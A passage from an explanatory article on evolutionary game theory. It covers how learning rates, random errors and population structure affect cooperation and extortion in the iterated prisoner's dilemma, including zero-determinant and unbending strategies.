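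After a disturbance, populations with varied learning rates returned to strategies that reliably reciprocate cooperation in all 500 simulations, while populations with equal rates did so in none of their 500.

Small random errors in learning also led a large population to cooperate, even when everyone learned at the same rate, but a pair of learners with such errors still ended up defecting. According to Wolfe and Plotkin, other work by McAvoy and colleagues also found that large populations of learners can succeed where pairs fail. So two selfish learners typically end up defecting, but this is not true of selfish learners in general.

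### Learners and extortioners

How extortion fares depends on who adapts to whom. Slow learners can help cooperation within a single population, but slow adaptation between two populations helps extortioners.

Researchers still often test learners against extortioners that don't adapt. For example, *A multi-agent reinforcement learning framework for exploring dominant strategies* (2025) sets learning programs against eight fixed zero-determinant strategies, including extortion strategies with factors of 2, 3 and 4. A learner that finds its best reply to these extortion strategies will cooperate fully, so these tests can't show whether extortion would survive if the extortioner also had to adapt.

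Chen and Fu include win-stay, lose-shift among the "unbending" strategies that lead an adapting extortioner to demand less, but it does so only if T + S is below 2P. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, an extortioner earns more against it by demanding more. The extortioner averages about 2 when χ is just above 1, 2.36 when χ is 3, and close to 2.67 when χ is very large.

*Unbending strategies shepherd cooperation and suppress extortion in spatial populations* (2024) reports that unbending players also restrain the spread of extortioners in populations where people interact only with their neighbours, however large the extortion factor is. Unbending players do as well as unconditional cooperators when the two meet, but lower the payoffs of nearby extortioners. A player who refuses to adjust may lose points against an extortioner but still help cooperative neighbours by making extortion less profitable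 to copy.
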